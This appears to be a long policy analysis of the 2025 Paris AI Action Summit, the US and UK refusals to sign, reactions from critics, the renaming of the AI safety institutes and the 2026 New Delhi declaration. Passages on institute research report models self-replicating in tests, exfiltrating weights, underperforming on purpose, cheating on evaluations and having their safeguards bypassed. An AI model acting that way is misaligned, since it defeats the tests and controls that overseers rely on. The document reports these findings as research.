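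The idea was also circulating before the summit. When Bradley predicted that signing would not suit the United States, he added that in that case Britain "should strongly consider also declining to sign". Henry de Zoete, another former government adviser on AI, praised the decision afterwards for winning goodwill while losing little. His claim that Britain lost little is persuasive, since signing would have committed it to almost nothing in practice. But neither man was in government at the time, so their comments show that informed people saw a diplomatic advantage in refusing without establishing that ministers refused for that reason.

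Downing Street denied the connection. "This isn't about the US," the spokesman told reporters. "This is about our own national interest." LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration* (2025) reports that Alex Norris, another minister, made the same point the next morning. These denials are weak evidence, because a government would issue them whether or not they were true. City AM reports that the spokesman also said officials "were not aware of the US reasons or position". This may have been accurate in a narrow sense, because the United States had published no reasons. It is hard to accept as a general description, because the American objections were in the press by Monday and Britain was taking part in the same negotiations.

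Other evidence counts against the view that Britain was simply following the United States. The day before the refusal, Kyle said that Britain would go ahead with mandatory safety testing that would cover American AI companies, and that it would not soften its online safety rules to appease Washington. Both positions were similar to the regulation Vance attacked the next day. A government whose main aim was to please the new administration would probably have kept quiet about them, at least that week.

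The two explanations are compatible. Britain may have found the text weak, tried and failed to improve it, and then found it much easier not to sign because the United States was not signing either. If the United States had signed, Britain, which founded the summit series, would have been refusing to join almost everyone else, including its closest ally. Once the United States declined, signing would have put Britain in public disagreement with Washington over a document it did not much like. This seems the most likely account, but confirming it would require the negotiating record or a candid minister.

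### Two refusals with different causes

Law Gazette wrote that the two countries had declined "apparently for contrary reasons", and the evidence mostly supports this. As far as has been reported, the Americans objected to what the statement included, while the British officially objected to what it left out. France could have met most of the American objections by deleting a few phrases, but it would have had to write new passages to fill the gaps that British ministers complained about.

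A different statement might have satisfied both governments. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that cooperation on the security risks of the most advanced models should threaten Vance's vision less than a broad agenda would, because it does not require burdensome rules across all of society. Vance's remarks about adversaries and dangerous capabilities are consistent with this. A short text on weapons and cyberattacks could have addressed the British complaint about security while including little that the Americans were known to dislike. Agreeing on language about loss of control would have been harder, especially if the United States really had ruled out any mention of existential risk.

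The evidence for the two refusals also differs in quality. Downing Street and several ministers gave Britain's reason publicly, and it barely changed between February and July. Their statements show what the government wanted people to believe, and the contents of the summit statement make that reason plausible. Washington's influence on the decision is still an inference from timing and interest. For the United States, the public record covers the refusal and the administration's general hostility to regulation, but the specific objections come from unnamed people. Reporters and analysts inferred the link between the speech and the refusal.

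Neither refusal shows much about how seriously the government took frontier risk. The statement contained so little on the subject that a government worried about dangerous models had grounds to reject it, while one with no interest in them could sign it without changing anything. France signed even though its organisers had dismissed loss of control as science fiction. Vance's speech is much better evidence than the refusal that the new American administration wanted to discuss other subjects. Britain's position is easier to judge by whether the government kept funding its institute and introduced the mandatory testing that Kyle had promised.

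## How safety researchers, companies and other critics read the summit

Few people outside government had much praise for the Paris statement, but its critics wanted very different things. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a company statement, largely because he thought leaders lacked urgency about what very powerful AI might soon do. In *The Paris AI Summit*, the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green also called it a missed opportunity, but they were pleased that leaders had talked less about threats to human survival. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, Müller and Spielkamp, the directors of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thought governments had missed the chance to offer an alternative to ever larger models.

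### The charge that leaders ignored the gravest risks

Stuart Russell made the most severe accusation. Transformer quotes him calling the statement's failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". He expanded on this a year later at the New Delhi summit, where Fortune (2026) reports him saying that governments were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", which he called "a total dereliction of duty". His argument is that companies are endangering people who never agreed to the risk, and that governments have a duty to stop them.

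This argument doesn't require disaster to be likely, since even a small chance of a very large disaster can justify government action, as it does in aviation. But "unprecedented" is hard to defend as a description of the Paris statement. The International AI Safety Report records disagreement among its experts about whether loss of control was even plausible, and the statement removed no existing protection. Russell's accusation seems fairer as a judgement on governments' whole approach to AI than on one six-paragraph document.

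Yoshua Bengio's disappointment was more about evidence. When he presented the safety report just before the summit, he said that proof of risks such as biological attacks and cyberattacks was "steadily appearing", according to The Sun. He also feared a loss of control over AI in the longer term. Governments had asked for the report, so he had good reason to expect leaders to discuss it.

Other critics wanted specific additions to the text. In Transformer's report on the leaked draft, Andrea Miotti of Control AI called it "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". He wanted leaders to address the security risks of superintelligent systems, which would be far more capable than people. An anonymous governance expert wanted governments to declare that they would prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a few years. AGI is roughly a system that can do most intellectual work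 as well as people can. Herbie Bradley, the former British institute employee, complained that the draft had nothing concrete on technical research or government testing. Leaders could have partly answered Bradley with one sentence supporting the existing network of safety institutes. Miotti's request was much harder to meet, because leaders would have had to accept a forecast that many of them doubted.

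Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, told Davies in *'Devoid of any meaning'* that the statement's "appeasing words" were a step backwards and that its weakness had led countries not to sign. His account of why countries didn't sign fits Britain's official explanation but not the reported American objections, which were to words the statement did contain.

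The Future of Life Institute gave the organisers interim recommendations in November 2024 and published its final list, *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (2025), four days before leaders met.

| Request | Result in Paris |
|---|---|
| A session of independent experts on the likelihood of loss of control | Discussed at side events |
| "Red lines" on autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception | None in the statement |
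| Safety frameworks submitted well ahead of the summit and open to public scrutiny | Several published shortly before the summit, but not presented there |
| Independent verification of leading companies' systems | Nothing in the statement |
| A regular schedule of summits, with future hosts announced | Nothing in the statement, although India was expected to host next |
| An independent foundation for public-interest AI | The Current AI foundation |

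The last request shows that the institute was not asking France to return to a summit about safety alone. It had also thanked Emmanuel Macron for his "clear focus on Action". France adopted little from the list beyond what fitted its own plans.

After the statement leaked, the Future of Life Institute called on countries not to sign it, according to CSIS. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, the forecaster Wildeford was "glad" that the United States and Britain had refused to sign, because the statement ignored the misuse and control problems that France had acknowledged at Bletchley. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, the blogger thezvi called the text "actively worse than nothing".

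There is a reasonable argument for this position, since a weak statement with universal support can become the standard for the next one and lets leaders say they have dealt with the subject. But refusing to sign helps only if the government also asks for something stronger. Britain asked for this in general terms, while the United States apparently did not ask at all, and thezvi accepts that the United States refused for the wrong reasons.

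thezvi also described the summit as "centrally coordination against AI Safety", which goes too far. The blogger complained that the draft had not a word on transparency or earlier commitments, but it mentioned both, if only briefly. Officials and developers also spent a session in Paris on risk thresholds. "Neglect" is a better description of what the French organisers did.

The same post quotes Stephen Casper, an AI researcher, who asked readers to imagine that the 2015 Paris climate summit had become an "Energy Action Summit", raised money for fossil fuels and ignored the UN climate panel's reports. The comparison shows how strange the change looked to people who had worked on the first two summits. It is unfair in one respect, because governments went into the 2015 climate talks with decades of measurements and a treaty, while the first full AI safety report was two weeks old.

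### What the companies wanted

Amodei's statement was unusually detailed for a company head. He expected AI systems to amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. He wanted the next summit to concentrate on three subjects:

- keeping democracies ahead in AI, with more attention to who controls the supply of chips;
- security risks, from terrorists using AI to make weapons to AI systems that deceive their users and pursue unintended goals;
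- the effects on work, which governments should measure now so that they can later ensure everyone shares in the gains.

Most specifically, he asked governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans, which would have turned the main promise companies made in Seoul into an obligation. He also wanted governments to help outside evaluators measure dangerous capabilities.

A duty to publish a safety plan would have placed little new burden on Anthropic, which had published its own in September 2023. JD Vance's suspicion of established companies that ask for safety rules therefore applies to Anthropic. Rob Reich, a political scientist, told Stanford HAI that DeepSeek's success made this suspicion untenable. That conclusion seems hasty, because DeepSeek showed only that a newcomer could compete under the rules of the time. A better answer, from Wildeford and thezvi, is that the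 largest technology companies mostly oppose regulation.

Tegmark's institute and Amodei had different priorities on China. The institute wanted France to reserve time for Chinese participants in the ministers' session, because unsafe systems built in China could harm the whole world. Amodei's first concern was to stop authoritarian countries from using AI to achieve military dominance. Someone could want both, but a summit about keeping democracies ahead would give China little reason to attend and even less reason to discuss the dangers of its own models.

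Other company heads, all of them selling AI, were happier. Sam Altman told Axios that the summit had a "very different energy" from Bletchley and Seoul, and that people were now excited and thought they might work out how to make AI safe. Sundar Pichai said the biggest risk could be missing out, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wanted faster adoption. OpenAI executives also told Axios that in private meetings leaders had been more interested in attracting data centres than in safety. That account may be slightly skewed, since leaders would naturally raise data centres with OpenAI, but it matches what Macron and Ursula von der Leyen said in public.

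### How a statement without legal force could have mattered

The critics' anger makes sense only if the wording of a non-binding statement matters. Transformer argued that countries faced a collective action problem, in which each gains from moving faster but all share the danger, so none will slow down alone. If so, even a strong Paris statement would not have solved the problem, because any signatory could have ignored it. Transformer acknowledged this when it called for an end to "non-binding commitments". A statement could have mattered only indirectly, and the evidence is much stronger for some possible indirect effects than for others.

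The evidence is strongest for the effect of deadlines. Wildeford credits the summit with spurring new safety frameworks from Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI. thezvi, though the most pessimistic about Paris, expected these frameworks to be the summit series' concrete legacy. Some of these companies might have published something eventually, but the timing is hard to explain without the deadline set in Seoul. The Paris statement set no deadline, and that probably mattered more than the loss of the word "catastrophic".

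Summits may also improve safety by drawing leaders' attention to it. Velasco and colleagues argue that the first two summits strengthened the safety teams inside AI companies. This is plausible, since a chief executive about to meet a prime minister has a reason to ask about the company's safety plan. Two of the memo's many contributors worked at Google DeepMind and may have seen this happen, but the memo contains no measurements of the effect.

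CSIS reports that none of the companies that had complied with the Seoul commitments presented its framework in Paris, and that they used the stage to show new products. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet wrote in a RUSI commentary that the programme had excluded follow-up from those companies. Wildeford said that Mistral had no framework and that "no one cares". The host could have embarrassed the companies that missed the deadline by giving a session to those that met it.

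The evidence is weakest for any effect on the budgets of AI safety institutes. Bletchley coincided with the creation of the British and American institutes, but later declarations seem to have had little influence on spending. Wildeford welcomed the new French and Indian institutes but pointed out that both were mainly joint programmes of existing organisations, with no new resources. France had signed every summit text, while Britain refused to sign in Paris and, according to Campos and Touzet, continued to invest in its institute. How much testing governments can do depends on their own budgets, which a stronger paragraph in the Paris text would probably not have changed quickly.

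### The case for less talk of extinction

Jovan Kurbalija of Diplo, an organisation that trains diplomats, gave the most enthusiastic defence of the summit. In an article published by eTrade for all, he called it "a leap forward" because it turned attention from speculative long-term risks to jobs, innovation and the public good. He agreed with the critics that the statement came close to ignoring safety, but thought this was the right outcome. He predicted that AI safety organisations would suffer much as fact-checkers had when Meta stopped using them.

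Tasioulas and colleagues were more moderate. They welcomed the shift from "AI safety" rhetoric to sustainability, human rights, inclusivity and the future of work, but were disappointed that democracies had failed to agree on how to regulate AI. They took several of Vance's arguments seriously and thought these supported more regulation than he wanted. They argued that governments should enforce competition law against large companies if those companies have too much power. They also thought that making AI help workers would require governments to support strong unions and reward uses of AI that make workers more productive instead of replacing them. Their disagreement with the safety researchers was therefore about which dangers to regulate.

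MacCarthy (2025), a Georgetown professor, took the title *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* from Tegmark's complaint to the Financial Times that the summit had "guillotined" the process begun at Bletchley. He called fears of human extinction a distraction from real dangers, and regretted that the United States and Britain had not confirmed the lower priority of those fears by signing the summit's declaration.

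But MacCarthy himself listed three urgent risks: disinformation, cyberattacks, and help with chemical and biological weapons. He wanted institutes to keep testing frontier models for all three, yet the Paris statement left out two of them. His evidence for a healthy "refocus" comes from Britain, whose institute dropped "safety" from its name soon after the summit and stressed weapons, cyberattacks and crime. He was also wrong that the Seoul summit had excluded almost every concern other than safety, since leaders there had discussed inclusion and the environment too.

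MacCarthy's list and the Future of Life Institute's red lines both cover weapons and cyberattacks. MacCarthy and the institute disagree mainly about systems that deceive people, seek power or improve themselves, which the institute regards as steps towards loss of control. A summit could have done useful work on the dangers both sides accepted without resolving that disagreement.

Critics of the focus on existential risk also assumed that it had crowded out other subjects. Leaders' time is limited, and Bletchley did take up a good deal of it. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh points out in his RUSI commentary that the UN, the OECD and the G20 were already working on AI's wider effects on society. Bletchley added a subject that these bodies had not concentrated on. Paris was also a partial test of the crowding-out argument, because existential risk got very little space there. If the argument was right,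 the summit should have produced much more action on present harms.

### Present harms were neglected too

Many of the people who work on present harms thought they had not. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who attended as delegates for the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, supported France's vision of AI in the public interest but feared that the race between countries would overwhelm it. They wanted workers to have a decisive say in whether and how employers use AI, but heard mostly about retraining. On climate, they thought the summit too often treated AI as a tool for sustainability and overlooked the strain it was causing. They also saw the prominence of military AI as a sign that the race was taking over.

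The Ada Lovelace Institute thought the summit offered little protection against either present or future risks. According to UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration ‘not strong enough’ says Lovelace Institute*, it complained that the agenda lacked the safety commitments of the earlier summits and that the declaration had no means of holding technology companies accountable for harm. It also worried that the public would end up paying "extortionate rent" to a few companies.

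Information integrity is the clearest case, since it was the only risk the signatories named. Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, welcomed the mention but found no concrete measures behind it. The Press Council of South Africa's *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action* sets out what the group wanted, including developer liability for harm to people's access to reliable news, a requirement that developers get publishers' consent and pay them, and criminal penalties for malicious deepfakes. The Paris statement contained none of these, only a promise to "keep addressing" the risks.

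Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, also wanted bolder action against AI-generated misinformation. But in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), Full Fact's head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, criticised Britain's refusal to sign, which he thought put the country's reputation for safe and ethical AI at risk. Wildeford had praised the same decision. They disagreed partly about whether a government gains more influence by joining a weak agreement or by staying out. Dudfield's case would have been stronger if the statement had contained commitments that Britain could have pressed others to carry out.

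Labour and environmental campaigners had similar complaints. Christy Hoffman, head of the union federation UNI Global Union, warned in remarks prepared for the summit that AI could displace many millions of workers within five years. Müller and Spielkamp welcomed Current AI but refused to join France's Coalition for Sustainable AI because its founding document imposed no enforceable obligations. They described such efforts as "window-dressing". David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Davies that the statement did not adequately address real-world harms. He also wanted more discussion of fair terms between large technology companies and smaller countries.

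Some reactions were more positive. Nicolas Moës of The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, called the energy observatory an "important step forward", and Jessica Galissaire looked forward to its results. But Galissaire said the signatories had "just committed to talking more" about fundamental rights.

These criticisms are strong evidence against the idea that Paris gave up work on future risks to protect people from present ones. Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose main concern is advanced AI, also wrote that discussion of current harms was "notably muted". The summit mostly promoted investment and adoption. Both groups of critics wanted governments to place obligations on AI companies, but the statement contained none. The two groups might have had more influence if they had asked for obligations together, for example by jointly demanding independent testing.

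### One forum or two

By the end of the summit, India was expected to host the next one, and safety researchers had to decide whether to try to return the series to a focus on safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought trying would be a mistake. He argued that a summit covering faster AI development, extreme risk, inclusion and social harms would confuse problems that are easier to understand separately, turn advocates for each issue against one another, and produce watered-down results on all of them. He wanted safety and security to have their own channels, with close involvement from technical and security experts.

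He proposed starting with Britain and the United States, which had the strongest testing institutes and most of the leading developers. They would test frontier models before release and help companies improve their safety frameworks, then bring in allies. Cooperation with China could begin with threats that no major government welcomes, such as criminals using a powerful model to attack infrastructure or commit large-scale fraud. Singapore might act as a go-between.

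This plan fits the dangers well, since a few governments have influence over nearly all frontier developers. Its main weakness is that it depends on Washington, and it was not yet clear that the American institute would survive. Quiet technical channels would also lack the public deadline that had pushed companies to publish their frameworks.

In January 2025, shortly before the summit, Velasco and colleagues had suggested a compromise that would keep a single series but divide it into two tracks. The first would deal with the governance of advanced AI and be the focus of governments' political declarations. The second, inspired by the French programme, would explore AI's benefits with a much wider group. Three successive hosts would plan the agenda together, supported by a small permanent team, and technical and ministerial meetings between the annual summits would check progress on earlier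 promises. These arrangements would have addressed a failure in Paris, where nobody was responsible for the risk thresholds that ministers had discussed in Seoul.

The serious objection to this design is the membership of the first track. The memo suggests 15 countries and the European Union, with no country from Africa or Latin America. The list omits Kenya, a member of the safety institutes' network, and Brazil, which signed the Bletchley Declaration. First-track countries would choose the hosts from among themselves. Leading AI companies would also attend, possibly as observers, so OpenAI could attend meetings closed to most of the world's governments.

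The memo acknowledges the tension between legitimacy and getting things done, and responds that countries with fewer resources already take part in global institutions that discuss AI more broadly. That is a good answer on jobs or access to computing power, but a weaker one on frontier risk, because a pandemic started with AI's help would not be confined to the 16 members. Countries with no frontier developer therefore still have an interest in what developers must test for. The first track could give them a say by publishing its evidence and asking for comments before it agrees on thresholds.

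Campos and Touzet favoured two tracks but thought a new forum might be necessary if that failed. They took inspiration from a 1955 conference in Geneva, where governments shared technical knowledge about civilian uses of nuclear power. This helped create an international forum for discussing its dangers during the Cold War. The example supports two tracks better than complete separation, because governments' interest in the benefits brought them into a discussion of the risks. France had a similar opportunity at the Paris summit but did not use it.

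Others disagreed about whether the series should continue. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for no more summits because Paris had produced so little, and that they would prefer to work through the UN and existing partnerships. *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025), a commentary for the European Policy Centre in Brussels, argued that staying involved was still the best hope of international coordination on AI safety. Torchio's position seems more sensible for that moment, since the UN dialogue and scientific panel did not yet exist and ending the series would have removed the only regular meeting that had produced company commitments on frontier risk.

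The organisers have not adopted the two-track design. In a July 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues found that the series still relied on informal arrangements and each host's priorities, and again called for two tracks and a more durable secretariat. The nonprofit Partnership on AI has promised to do some of the missing follow-up by tracking commitments made at past and future summits. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026 (Brookings, 2026). The Dialogue makes a smaller group easier to justify than it was in early 2025, because the countries left out now have another place to discuss AI, although they cannot negotiate there directly over what frontier developers must do.

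## From Paris to the New Delhi summit, February 2025 to February 2026

Three days after the Paris summit ended, Britain took the word "safety" out of the name of its AI institute. The United States did the same in June 2025, and in February 2026 India hosted a summit whose declaration does not use the word. Paris set a direction for summit declarations, but despite their new names, the two institutes kept testing models for dangerous capabilities and mostly gave up work on bias and individual rights.

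### The British institute

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the original British plan, describes four kinds of test. Staff would check whether a model could help people commit cybercrime or acquire weapons, and whether its safeguards could withstand a determined attacker. They would look for abilities that might lead to loss of control, such as deceiving operators or copying itself. They would also study harm to society, including manipulation, biased outputs, discrimination and damage to privacy or democracy.

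Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would keep working on chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. Kyle added a criminal misuse team, run with the Home Office, to cover fraud and the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. He also narrowed the institute's remit so that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

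In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said that other programmes in his department would deal with bias, including one that supports technical and social remedies for discrimination. He did not say that any of them would test frontier models, so this was probably a loss for people who wanted the government to check those models for discrimination. The mention of freedom of speech is stranger, because it was not among the institute's stated priorities in 2023. JD Vance had complained in Paris about ideological bias and threats to free speech, and Kyle may have chosen the phrase partly to reassure Washington. Kyle himself said the change brought the institute "into line with public expectations".

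The announcement did not mention loss of control, and in his Munich speech Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists". But in his letter, dated 24 February, he cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and wrote that "we cannot afford to ignore them". He was using the report to justify policy within two weeks of the summit, whose closing statement had not mentioned it.

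Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change". Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025) records him telling Parliament that the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focused on". The institute's later work mostly supports this claim. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* covers six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The autonomous systems team studies whether models could evade human control and whether they tend to try. The team had built 50 tasks to test the separate skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, including one in which the model tries to smuggle out a model's weights while doing a legitimate job.

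The UK AI Security Institute published its first public results on trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, after testing more than 30 advanced models. Success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The tests were simplified, and the researchers had no evidence of a model trying to replicate without a prompt. Some models could also deliberately underperform in a test when told to, though none had done so spontaneously. These results make it harder to justify leaving loss of control out of a summit, because some of the abilities a model would need to escape human control were improving quickly.

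The results on misuse were more immediately worrying. People without scientific training had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan for recovering a virus when they used frontier models rather than only the internet, though such a plan is still far from a weapon. The researchers also found ways round the safeguards of every system they tested, although the strongest safeguards took much more effort to defeat than before.

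Some research on society also continued. *Our 2025 year in review*, by the UK AI Security Institute's director (Beaumont, 2025), describes a "more focused remit" but also a study of AI persuasion with over 76,000 participants. In May 2026 the institute published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee. It is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, which does not suggest that ministers had lost interest in it.

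### The American institute

The American change was larger. *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024), published by ANSI, which coordinates voluntary standards in the United States, describes an institute concerned with risks to "national security, public safety, and individual rights". On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Donald Trump's commerce secretary, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed "under the guise of national security", although the old institute had no power to censor or regulate anyone.

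CAISI's new remit does not mention individual rights or public safety. CAISI still does testing under voluntary agreements with companies, and its staff are asked to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Loss of control is not listed. The words "such as" allow work on it, but "demonstrable" probably discourages work on a danger that has not yet happened outside a test.

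Lutnick also gave the centre tasks that have little to do with safety. It would compare American AI systems with those of adversaries and look for hidden backdoors in foreign models. It would also represent the United States abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and help ensure American "dominance" of international standards. A testing body that must also defend its country's companies against foreign rules has a conflict of interest, especially if its own tests reveal a problem that would justify such rules.

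Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) thought the new name marked a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness". Carvao's account better fits the center's remit, but MacKenzie's is closer to what the staff went on to do, at least on misuse.

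The centre has since changed its name again. Trump ordered the government to call AI "super intelligence", according to Dinner (2026) in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, an account of NASA's efforts to comply. The centre, which is part of NIST, the federal standards agency, became CAISSI. Its remit, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is almost the same as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. The new name is weak evidence of concern about safety, since the government adopted safety researchers' term for their worst fears without adding those fears to the centre's duties.

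The centre's recent work listed by NIST includes assessments of two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, a joint exercise with the British institute, and advice on preparing for incidents during the training and testing of powerful systems. The centre is also taking comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model improves what its user can do. Governments would need such measurements to set the risk thresholds they had discussed in Seoul. Staff have written about AI agents that cheat on evaluations, which matters for loss of control because a developer cannot rely on a test that a model can cheat.

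The renamed institutes therefore shifted their focus in nearly the opposite direction from the Paris summit. Governments in Paris gave more space to AI's effects on society and very little to weapons, while the institutes kept their work on weapons and cyberattacks and gave up work on rights or discrimination. Both avoided the word "safety", and the international network of institutes soon dropped it too. Beaumont records the network's new name as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

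### What governments signed in New Delhi

India held the AI Impact Summit from 16 to 21 February 2026. It organised the programme around seven themes, which it called chakras: skills, social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth. Safety came under trustworthy AI, so it was one topic among several, roughly as it had been in Paris.

The New Delhi declaration gives less attention to safety. The full text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has about 890 words, slightly more than the Paris statement. By the same count, "risk", "frontier" and "safety" never appear, whereas "risk" appeared 1.3 times per 1,000 words in the Paris statement. Of the words that set the declaration's tone, "voluntary" is probably the most common, appearing ten times.

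The count slightly exaggerates the difference between Paris and New Delhi, because most of the Paris uses of "safety" had no practical content. The New Delhi text also has a section headed "Secure and Trusted AI". In it, the endorsing governments recognised "the importance of security in AI systems", said it was important to understand "potential security aspects" better, and supported "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that enable innovation. They named no dangers, and left out information integrity, the one risk in the Paris statement.

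The section's only specific result is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices. It could help countries without their own testing institute, which makes it more useful than a general reference to safety. But using it is voluntary, and the governments did not say which models anyone should test or what should happen after a bad result. They also did not mention the companies' Seoul commitments, the network of institutes or any earlier summit.

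Negotiators had settled all this before leaders arrived. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that officials circulated on 10 February, has the same security section as the final text, word for word. Some of the softening may have come earlier. India had named two of the themes "Safe and Trusted AI" and "Inclusion for Social Empowerment", but both the draft and the final text use "secure" instead of "safe" and "access" instead of "inclusion".

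### Why the United States and Britain signed this time

Both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Published totals differ because more endorsements came in after the summit. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 88 on 21 February and 91 three days later. The list with the declaration's full text has 92 entries: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

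The New Delhi list is much longer than the one from Paris and politically broader. It includes Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and is the first since Bletchley to include both the United States and China. Of the six Bletchley parties that had not signed in Paris, all but Türkiye signed in New Delhi. So did another 34 countries that had not signed in Paris, among them Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Peru. Seven Paris signatories did not sign, including Nigeria, South Africa and Thailand, and neither did the African Union Commission.

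The text makes the American signature easy to understand. India avoided most of what the Americans had reportedly disliked in the Paris statement.

| Reported American objection in Paris | Paris statement | New Delhi declaration |
|---|---|---|
| "Inclusive" and "sustainable" | Both in the title | Neither word appears |
| International frameworks | "Taking into account international frameworks" | "In complementarity with" existing initiatives, "while respecting national sovereignty" |
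| International governance | One of six priorities | Absent |
| The United Nations | Included | Absent |
| Environmental impacts | Included, mainly as energy use | Included, as demands on energy and natural resources |
| Existential risk | Absent | Absent |

This match makes the anonymous reports about why the United States refused in Paris more credible, although it does not prove that American negotiators asked India for the changes. Washington also had other reasons to support the New Delhi declaration. During the summit India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains, and refusing the host's declaration in the same week would have been awkward. Fortune described India's joining as a sign of warming relations after a quarrel over India's purchases of Russian oil.

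Britain's decision to sign is harder to reconcile with its ministers' complaints a year earlier about the Paris text's treatment of global governance and national security. The New Delhi declaration contains nothing on global governance and only general phrases about security, so a government applying the same standard to both texts should have refused to sign either.

Ministers could reply that they had objected in Paris to an unclear plan for governance, and that the New Delhi text contained no such plan. The word "security" may also have appealed to a government that had just renamed its institute. But the simplest difference between the two summits is that the United States also signed in New Delhi. This makes it more likely that the American position had strongly influenced Britain in Paris, whatever Downing Street said at the time.

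Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) reports that all members of the G7, the group of large rich democracies, signed. This has some value for safety, because a summit series without the United States could do little about frontier models, most of whose developers are American. India brought the United States back, and a later host may be able to use that. The tradeoff was a text that commits its signatories to so little that almost any government could sign it.

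### Company promises and the second safety report

Leading frontier developers and some Indian companies also made new promises in New Delhi, endorsing the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments announced by the Indian government. The companies promised to share evidence about how people use AI, so that governments can study its effects on jobs and skills. They also promised to improve how they test models in different languages and cultural settings.

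Fortune called these "a pair of safety commitments", which overstates their bearing on safety. Data on how people use AI is useful for economic policy, and after the Paris summit Dario Amodei had asked governments to measure AI's effects on work. Testing in more languages is more relevant to safety, since a model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in a language its developer tested less. Both promises fall far short of what companies had accepted in Seoul. The New Delhi summit would have been a natural occasion to ask Mistral, Z.ai and the other signatories without a published framework what had happened to theirs.

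Governments also had a newer review of the evidence than in Paris. Yoshua Bengio's group had published the second International AI Safety Report 16 days before the date of the declaration. The report said that in 2025 several companies had added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It also warned that models were increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

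The endorsing governments did not mention the report in their New Delhi declaration. The Paris organisers could say that the first edition had only just come out. By New Delhi the report was an established annual publication on a known schedule, so the second omission looks more deliberate.

### What France's envoy said

Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI, spoke in New Delhi on 20 February. "In Paris, we spoke about action," she said, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale* (2026). "This year in Delhi, we speak about impact." Most of her examples were practical, such as a phone app that listens to coughs for early signs of tuberculosis and an agreement between France and India to share health data while protecting privacy.

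Bouverot's speech is also some of the best evidence that parts of the Paris programme had lasted. Current AI, the public-interest foundation that began in Paris, was launching an open hardware tool for translation with an Indian partner. France and India were jointly chairing a working group of the Coalition for Sustainable AI and starting a competition for energy-efficient systems. These projects are small, but a year later each had an organisation and someone responsible for it, both of which the thresholds lacked when leaders left Paris.

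Near the end she said that "we must speak about safety", and added, "Especially for children." She wanted stronger age checks and action against cyberbullying, which she described as a priority for Emmanuel Macron. In July 2024 she had said that talk of safety tended to hold people back. She now used the word differently, but she had not changed her mind about frontier risk. She did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and the harms she named, though serious, call more for rules on apps and online platforms than for tests of frontier models.

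### How far the series had moved

The memo that Velasco and colleagues wrote before Paris is a useful standard for judging New Delhi, because they could not have fitted it to the result. They considered three possible scopes for the summit series, all centred on advanced AI. Governments could discuss only the governance of advanced AI, add the benefits of those same systems, or add wider topics such as misinformation and the future of work. They placed the Paris summit in the third group.

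The New Delhi declaration does not fit any of them, since it contains nothing specific to the most capable systems. Velasco and colleagues had warned that the summits' focus might drift, and that later hosts might know less about advanced AI safety than the early ones. They compared the series with the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and credited part of its success to a clearly defined scope. A treaty with binding limits is a demanding comparison for a summit declaration, but their point about scope holds up well, because a government reading the New Delhi text could not tell which AI systems call for special care.

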